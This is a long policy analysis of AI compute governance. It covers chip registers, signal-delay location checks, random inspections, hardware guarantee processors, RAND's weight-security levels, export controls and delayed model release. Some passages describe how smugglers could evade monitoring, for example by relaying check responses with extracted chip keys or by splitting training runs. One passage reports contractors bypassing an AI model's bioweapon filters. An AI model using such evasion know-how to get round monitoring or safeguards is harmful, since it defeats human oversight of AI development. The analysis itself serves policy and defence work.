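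Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect. A reprocessing plant handles plutonium in liquids and powders, so it can never measure the amount exactly. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so a careful count should have almost no error. Nvidia's difficulty in finding 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips was a failure to keep track of where they were.

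The legal basis for interdiction is also weaker for chips. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all countries to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. Nothing similar requires them to control AI chips, so a country that smuggled servers pass through may have no legal reason to stop them.

### Proposals based on nuclear controls

Hendrycks and colleagues would track AI chips as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with good records could be exempt from licensing if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, watch camera feeds from them, and confirm that owners had destroyed chips they declared obsolete. Violators would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases.

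Hendrycks and colleagues think China could support keeping chips from terrorists and small hostile states for the same reason the United States wants Russia to guard its uranium, which is that neither side gains if outsiders get it. This is plausible for terrorists, but less persuasive while US controls treat China itself as the main country to exclude. The Soviet Union, by contrast, helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group as an exporter that already had nuclear weapons, and the group's rules did not threaten its arsenal.

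They also expect that the threat of sabotage would give countries leverage to demand inspections of a rival's AI projects. Events in Iran suggest that such threats can instead hinder inspections. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its nuclear sites had been attacked again in a war that began in February 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran may be using the threats as an excuse, and one case proves little. But the attacks damaged its known plants and left inspectors knowing less about what remained.

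Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the NPT. Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that failed to meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A country that later complied could buy again. The agreement would develop in four stages:

1. A registry of the best chips, starting with reports from six companies.
2. Records of who is responsible for each chip, with random audits.
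3. Security features built into the chips.
4. A ban on large chip sales to countries that stay outside the system.

Belfield expects countries to join partly to keep their access to chips and partly to prevent "compute havens", where developers could avoid safety rules as companies avoid tax. Unlike under the present US controls, a country could regain access by accepting inspections. Agreeing on how to inspect could take a long time, since the IAEA was founded in 1957 but its members did not agree on a model for treaty inspections until the early 1970s.

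Belfield discusses several weaknesses. Restrictions encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, though in 2024 Belfield judged smuggling to be fairly small-scale. Later estimates make that judgement look too optimistic. The agreement could also seem as unfair as the NPT, because it would divide countries into those with the best chips and those without. An agency of US allies would probably be easier to create than one that included China, but it would leave out the main competitor of the American companies it inspected.

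The proposal also assumes that frontier training will keep needing much more computing power. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, was possible by 2030. If the largest runs grew at a steady rate from GPT-4's release in 2023 to reach that size, those of 2026 would use about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic gains or better methods of distributed training would weaken the case for the agreement. Barnett and Scher similarly note that AI projects are easy to see today because they need many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

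### Objections to treating chips like uranium

AI chips are general-purpose, so the same chip can train a model, recommend videos or help design a drug. Nuclear suppliers face this problem with dual-use goods, and handle it by asking who the buyer is and what the goods are for. That works for a pump, which usually stays in one factory doing one job. But a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model within hours, so its declared purpose is weak evidence of how it will be used next month.

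Private companies own most of the chips and do not want to reveal what they compute. The IAEA already inspects commercial nuclear plants, so private ownership alone does not rule out inspections. Trade secrets are a harder problem. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

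Companies sell AI chips in the millions, but the controls would not need to cover phones or ordinary computers. Belfield cites an estimate that the best AI chips are less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Most of them are in large data centres. The number of AI chips is a serious problem mainly for detecting small diversions.

AI chips become obsolete far sooner than plutonium, but this only partly helps limit the spread of AI. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a hidden stock stays usable for millennia. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because a developer has to keep buying new ones to compete. Suppliers therefore get repeated chances to refuse a sale, which helps them limit who stays at the frontier. But an old chip becomes more useful for reaching a fixed capability, because better methods reduce the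 number of operations required. If methods improve threefold a year, an H100 that still works in three years will be able to do what takes 27 H100s today. Someone who wants one dangerous capability could therefore hide old chips and wait for methods to improve.

Both proposals also compare chips with the wrong part of the nuclear system. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they make a product, the model weights, and can then make more. Nuclear inspectors track enriched uranium and can often use it to check what the centrifuges have done. AI inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on monitoring the chips, because weights emit no radiation, have no mass and can be in many places at once.

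Material accounting matters most when a country promises to give up something it already has. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before joining the NPT in 1991. IAEA inspectors later compared its enrichment plant's production records with the highly enriched uranium that remained, and found no sign that any was missing. A government that agreed to delete a dangerous model could show inspectors an erased disk, but they would have no similar way to check whether it had kept another copy.

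## Counting, locating and inspecting AI chips

Inspectors cannot account for every copy of a model's weights, so they have to monitor the chips instead. They need to know which chips exist, who holds them, where they are and what they are computing. Each requires a different method, and the methods depend on one another. For example, a location check is of little use if the regulator has no record of where the chip should be.

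### A register of chips

Phone networks already keep a register of this kind. Every mobile phone has a unique number, and the network looks it up in a list of stolen phones before connecting it, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank). A register of AI chips could work like this:

1. The factory gives each chip a serial number and a secret digital key, and reports the number to the register.
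2. Whoever sells the chip reports the buyer and the place where the chip will be used.
3. The owner reports any later move, resale or destruction.
4. The regulator compares these entries with location checks and inspections.

Chips are most vulnerable to smuggling when they are resold. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and a smuggler can intervene at each sale, according to an interview by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing where every chip belongs, however often it changes hands.

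A smuggler can also copy a serial number onto another chip. One possible defence is to identify each chip by the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves, but Ansari notes that this needs more research.

### Checking location by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply from a chip proves that the chip is nearby. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a random number.
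2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. It works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and 200 km in optical fibre. A chip that replies within one millisecond is therefore at most 150 km away, or 100 km if the signal went through fibre. The 150 km limit is safer, because radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

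Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, more than 2,000 km from mainland China. A signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to the mainland and back, even in a vacuum. If a Singapore landmark gets a reply from a chip in five milliseconds, that chip is not in mainland China.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because the network may be busy, the cable may take a long route, or the owner may have delayed the answer on purpose. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a landmark but cannot show that it is in China. IAPS expects the method to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the technique. Landmarks have to be close to the data centres, especially those near borders.

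A regulator that assumes ordinary internet speeds can also make mistakes in the smuggler's favour. If it assumes 60 km of distance per millisecond of round-trip time, a reply after 30 milliseconds suggests that the chip is within 1,800 km. But a chip connected by a private fibre line could reply in that time from 3,000 km away.

GPS is far more precise, but IAPS notes that someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment, and the real signals may not reach inside a data centre. CSET compared five kinds of location check, including video and mail-in inspections, and found that only signal delay and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough.

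IAPS estimated that a software scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. Disconnecting the chip is an obvious way to avoid a check. The regulator would then know that something may be wrong, but not where the chip went.

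### Random inspections

Someone then has to go and look. Inspectors could draw serial numbers at random from the register, find those chips, and ask each one to sign a random number to prove its identity. If a share p of the registered chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of chips missing, but hardly at all on the total number of chips, as long as there are many more chips than checks.

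| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Random checks easily detect large-scale diversion. In a case like Megaspeed's, where Nvidia's first audit could not find 50,000 of 136,000 chips, ten random checks would have had a 99 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

The formula assumes that inspectors sample chips from every site. Checking many chips at a few sites is cheaper but less reliable. If all the missing chips are registered to one of 100 sites, inspectors who visit ten sites have a 10 per cent chance of visiting that one. Chips can also be missing for reasons other than smuggling. If half a per cent of chips are away for repair and nobody has updated the register, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

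Inspections also work better when they are unexpected, because an owner with enough warning can borrow chips or move them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the US bill on chip tracking would require only "periodic" audits, which an owner may be able to predict.

Tavenner reports that CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks did. CSET recommends using signal-delay checks routinely and sending inspectors to follow up suspicious results. This would suit the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has difficulty catching smugglers because of its "extremely constrained resources," according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

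### Guarantees built into the hardware

A chip that is in the right place may still be used to train a forbidden model. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to make the hardware itself report on or limit its work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is the last of three papers that the British research agency ARIA commissioned on the idea.

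The design puts a second chip, called a guarantee processor, next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. All instructions and data to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. It can count operations, record a digital fingerprint of the training data, and sign a statement about what it observed. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

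Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. In a run at that limit on 32,000 chips, each guarantee processor would sign a record of about 3 × 10²¹ operations. A regulator could add up the signed totals without seeing the model or its data. The same hardware could enforce the limit by stopping the chip when its operating licence runs out.

Ansari describes two alternatives. The first scatters about 10,000 tiny off-switches across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up half a per cent of an H100, but Ansari doubts that switches so small leave enough room for protection against attack. The second uses counters that H100s already contain. It is the cheapest option but also the easiest to cheat, because the counters are meant for finding faults and the owner can reach them through the chip's built-in software.

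Nobody has built a working flexHEG. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, though early versions may have weak security. Nobody has measured how much the chip would slow down if all its data went through another processor. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls in general would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. If work began now, the controls would therefore be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. By then other countries may be making good chips without them.

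Rival governments would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build one and make every output pass through both, with the device locking if the two processors disagree. In their illustration, this might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent. The blocs could also design the device together and justify each choice to one another, which would make it harder to insert a hidden weakness.

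Factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. These tests would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1 per cent chance if there were ten. This is a serious weakness, because a single altered device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

### Checking what a cluster computes

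Until such hardware exists, inspectors have to infer what a cluster is doing from outside. Electricity use is the simplest sign. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, whereas a run on 32,000 H100s would draw about 40 megawatts. But a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that recognises training from several signals is more accurate, but researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

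A stronger method checks the training record itself:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and notes which data came next.
2. Built-in software on the chips sends fingerprints of those weights to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. Inspectors pick segments of the run at random.
4. They repeat those segments on a cluster that both sides trust, and compare the resulting weights with the record.

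The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If the developer falsified 1 per cent of the segments, repeating 300 segments chosen at random would catch the fraud with 95 per cent probability. If the run had 30,000 segments and used 10²⁶ FLOP, renting chips for the check would cost $1 million to $2.1 million. Researchers have not yet produced a secure and efficient version of this method. It also covers only runs that the developer declares, so inspectors would still have to account for what the chips did the rest of the time.

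Some chips can already run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about it, which would let a developer prove a fact about its work without revealing the model. According to Ansari, this does not yet work across many AI chips at once, so developers cannot use it to prove facts about a frontier training run.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari based the ratings on published descriptions and chose the more cautious one where those disagreed. The table gives the ratings for the methods in this section and a few related ones.

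| Rating | Methods |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspection; trade data; cloud billing records; rough power monitoring; recognising training when the owner cooperates |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers; location checks by signal delay; identity checks on cloud customers; recognising training when the owner hides it |
| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip; checking training records; flexHEGs; off-switches |
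| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them with digital keys |

The methods most useful for checking a treaty are mostly in the lower half. A government that started next year could count and locate chips, but would have to rely on trust for much of what the chips computed.

### Location checks in the United States

Congress has been considering compulsory location checks since May 2025, when a bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In mid-November, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

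The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, up from 180 days in the first version. The department could choose signal checks, inspections or another method. Companies would have to report chips whose location they could not confirm, but Rehman notes that the bill permits the department to keep a central record of chips without requiring it. The checks would be much less useful without that record.

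The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

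Other evidence supports Foster's claim that the checks are feasible. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). But Alphabet has no reason to evade its own tracking, so its experience is weak evidence of how well the checks would work against smugglers.

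On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It judges location partly by signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, under 2 per cent of the number Nvidia is likely to make this year. The requirement applies to companies like Megaspeed, but a smuggler could pose as another kind of business.

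US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can track a particular crate, but only until the buyer finds them.

### Chips sold before tracking starts

Millions of AI chips are already in use without any of this. Their share of the world's computing power will shrink quickly if sales keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that pace is steady, the total ever sold also doubles every nine months, and the untracked share t years after tracking starts is

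untracked share = 2^(−t ÷ 0.75)

The total would double four times in three years, so the old chips would make up one-sixteenth of it. If sales instead stop growing on the day tracking starts, as in the table's slump case, the old chips equal about 13 months of new sales.

| Time since tracking started | Untracked share if sales double every nine months | Untracked share if sales stop growing |
|---|---|---|
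| One year | 40% | 52% |
| Two years | 16% | 35% |
| Three years | 6% | 27% |

The calculation does not account for chips wearing out, which would lower the untracked share. It also assumes that every new chip enters the register. Huawei's chips would not under an American law, but Huawei's output this year is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. At this rate of growth, waiting a year to start the register makes the untracked stock two and a half times as large.

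Old chips remain a concern because better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach any given capability. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, that number falls 27-fold in three years, while the old chips' share of world computing power falls only 16-fold. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also register existing chips and large data centres, so that nobody could quietly gather old chips into a big cluster.

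### Tampering, trade secrets and control

How much tampering matters depends on who does it. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look for flaws in the chip's software, which existing protections can mostly handle. A well-funded criminal group could use commercial equipment to work out a chip's secrets from its power use, or disturb its voltage at the right moment to make a security check fail. A government laboratory could cut open a chip and rewire it, but doing that to thousands of chips would be impractical. A government would get further by planting a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip.

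This is fairly good news for a regulator trying to stop a large training run, because a cheater has to defeat the protections on many chips. It is less reassuring about location checks, because a smuggler who extracted the secret keys from a batch of chips could use a small device in Singapore to answer the checks in place of the chips.

The methods differ considerably in how much they reveal about a company's work. A location check gives the regulator a chip's identity and rough position, but not what it is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* treats this as a weakness, because a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for a firm with ties to China. To find out which, the regulator would have to check customers or computations, and companies have more to lose from those checks. FlexHEGs might reduce this conflict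 between verification and privacy by reporting only a total, but Ansari thinks no design can provide both perfectly.

Foreign buyers also worry that a chip that reports its location could have an off switch, which the United States would probably control. IAPS discusses "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. This would be far more effective against smuggled chips than location reports. It would also let Washington shut down a hospital's or a ministry's computers during a dispute, whereas the IAEA's nuclear inspectors cannot switch off a power station. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether built-in controls would make foreign customers lose trust in American technology.

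One proposal would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable chips, but nobody has worked out the details. Location reporting without an off-switch is easier for other countries to accept, and engineers can deliver it soon.

### Small clusters and single copies

Some computing will fall below any threshold. BLOOM's training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and a developer could in theory have presented it as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents. In one such project, the computers exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, which leaves little network traffic to notice. These models are far from the frontier. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people will always have small amounts of unregistered computing power, and aim their system at the most powerful models.

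None of these methods can detect one copied model running on a few machines. Kimi K3 needs eight large chips. If eight chips went missing from a year of Nvidia's production, inspectors would have to check about 1.8 million of the 5.9 million chips to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. Usually, no chips would be missing. The server would be in the register, it would respond promptly to the landmark from the right city, and an inspector would find all eight chips in the rack, doing the same kind of work as millions of others. A guarantee processor might one day block a forbidden model from running, but the holder could use an older chip without one.

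## Controls on weights and access, and time to prepare defences

Inspectors cannot find one copied model in an ordinary server room, so the remaining controls have to work before copies spread. Developers can guard the weights, governments can restrict who can use a model, and defenders can prepare before an equally capable open model appears.

### Security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. The study draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and a military takeover. The table gives the largest operation each level should withstand and some of the measures each level adds to those below it.

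| Level | Attacker | Largest operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Staff reach weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of defence |
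| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Storage with no outside connection; eight layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters a lot because the strongest states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and the first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026. RAND's experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

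State hackers often break into organisations through a supplier. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* describes the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software update. The update reached 18,000 organisations, and the hackers chose about 200 for further attack, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. They had about 14 months before anyone noticed.

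Frontier models are large enough that limiting outbound bandwidth can slow their theft. Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 agents, each writing 35 tokens per second. At roughly four bytes per token, their combined output is 140 kilobytes per second. If the hardware caps outbound traffic at that rate, copying out a three-terabyte model would take about 250 days, whereas a gigabit connection could transfer it overnight. The protection weakens as the service grows. A million agents would need a cap high enough to let the same file out in six hours, although a thief who used the whole channel would cut off every customer. Using 1 per cent of it would take 25 days.

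Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and harm legitimate customers. The experts agreed far more on confidential computing, which protects the weights while the chips are using them, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. None of these measures is worth applying to a model whose weights are already public.

### How secure the leading companies are

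Anthropic uses its own scale, called AI Safety Levels, for its published commitments. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the aim of the company's security controls as preventing the theft of weights. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy keeps the third level for its models and adds protection against insiders. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and cites RAND's SL4.

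A company can recommend a security level for the industry without having reached it. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Their names are not public, so outsiders can't check the rating. If the rating is right, the companies can keep out most criminals, but a determined government could probably steal their weights.

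### Legal controls on weights and access

The United States tried to control weights directly with its diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The government dropped the rule in May 2025. By Kaplan's account, the threshold would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

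On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework, under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

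No such order could have withdrawn GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai released that month.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but still lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

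If the final rules require even a simplified licence for each new set of weights, Beijing could slow the release of Chinese open models, which include most of the strongest open models. That would lengthen the capability lag more than any American rule on American weights.

### Limited and delayed release

Developers can also decide who gets a model. *Cut Off* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and that OpenAI restricted a similar model, GPT-5.5-cyber, through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic later sold one model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have identical weights according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Fable 5 is on general release, with extra software that blocks more kinds of dangerous request, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore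 also have Mythos 5.

Limits on access can fail even when no one steals the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

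Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, publishing them on 28 August 2026 after two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, quotes Z.ai as saying that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2, and 54.4 on a test of exploiting them, up from 24.4.

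The two weeks were about a tenth of the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Extra evaluation also does little to make an open model safe when its users can train away its refusals. Z.ai's licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to sell access to the model, so it does not hinder a lone attacker.

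### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argues that governments should use the capability lag to prepare. She calls this lag an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still build defences.

Toner objects to lasting controls on the grounds that a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year. If nuclear bombs needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Policing an AI capability indefinitely would likewise become more intrusive, and also less effective.

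Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which models exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They proposed reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

The time available can be written as a sum:

preparation time = warning before release + capability lag + deliberate delay

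One month's warning, AISI's lag of four to seven months for hacking skills and an added two-week delay together give defenders five and a half to eight and a half months to prepare.

The largest developers are the best source of warning, because they usually see a capability first. Toner praises them for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic, when it announced Mythos Preview, said AI could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders without access to the model therefore learned what to expect, although they could not use it to look for flaws themselves.

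Toner supports short delays, including the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private until open equivalents appear. She thinks many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her position. She is less confident about periods of very fast progress, when several new threats might arrive together. A new technique could also greatly improve the hacking ability of models that have already spread, leaving no time to prepare defences.

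### Software flaws and biological threats

Some software defence work can be done in a few months, including much of the bug-finding that selected defenders did with Mythos Preview. Governments can help with the slower work. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery after a large attack. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve basic security and use AI in their defences.

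But a fix protects only the machines that receive it. RAND describes ransomware that attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified from 2010 to 2012. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. An eight-month buffer would not have helped in either case unless someone had installed the updates.

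Biological defences usually take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and relied on years of earlier research. Toner's suggestions include vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. If one of these takes three years and the capability lag is four months, work has to begin 32 months before a frontier model has the dangerous capability. A two-week delay in publishing weights hardly changes that, so early warning matters much more in biology than for browsers.

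In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that can help beginners make known pathogens. Her evidence included OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no significant benefit from models from mid-2025, which suggests the warning came early. An early warning may lead governments to spend money sooner than necessary, but a late one does much more harm when defences take years to prepare. Stockpiles and disease monitoring would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

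### Concentration of power and weaker defenders

Restrictions can keep models from defenders as well as attackers, as Hugging Face found after the attack on its systems. Leicht expects access to depend increasingly on the US government and a short list of favoured companies, leaving most countries and small firms behind. An intelligence agency with early access might also keep newly found flaws for its own attacks instead of letting companies fix them.

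This inequality would remain even if models became cheaper. Leicht accepts that last year's capabilities get cheaper, but argues that people competing with rivals or defending against attackers need the best model available. Running that model for each additional customer takes scarce chips, so even a defender approved to use it may not be able to use it as much as they need.

Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards unmonitored channels. Gomes cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. The survey shows how easily people get around an employer's ban, but it is only indirect evidence of what attackers or governments would do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that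 nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military action.

One reply is that a restriction can be short and can give many more defenders access. Gomes suggests subsidising access to monitored cloud services, which would keep more users where someone can check for misuse. Leicht argues that stronger defences would reduce the pressure to restrict models. Countries without frontier developers could offer cheap energy for American data centres in return for guaranteed access.

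A developer with SL3 security cannot count on keeping a secret model from a hostile government for the four to seven months that defenders might otherwise have. If a state steals a restricted model, its hackers can use it at once, while hospitals and companies outside the approved group have to wait for an open equivalent. The risk of theft therefore makes it more urgent to decide which defenders get access. Giving more of them access through the developer's own servers would shorten the time they are at a disadvantage without giving them copies of the weights, but an attacker could misuse any of the new accounts.
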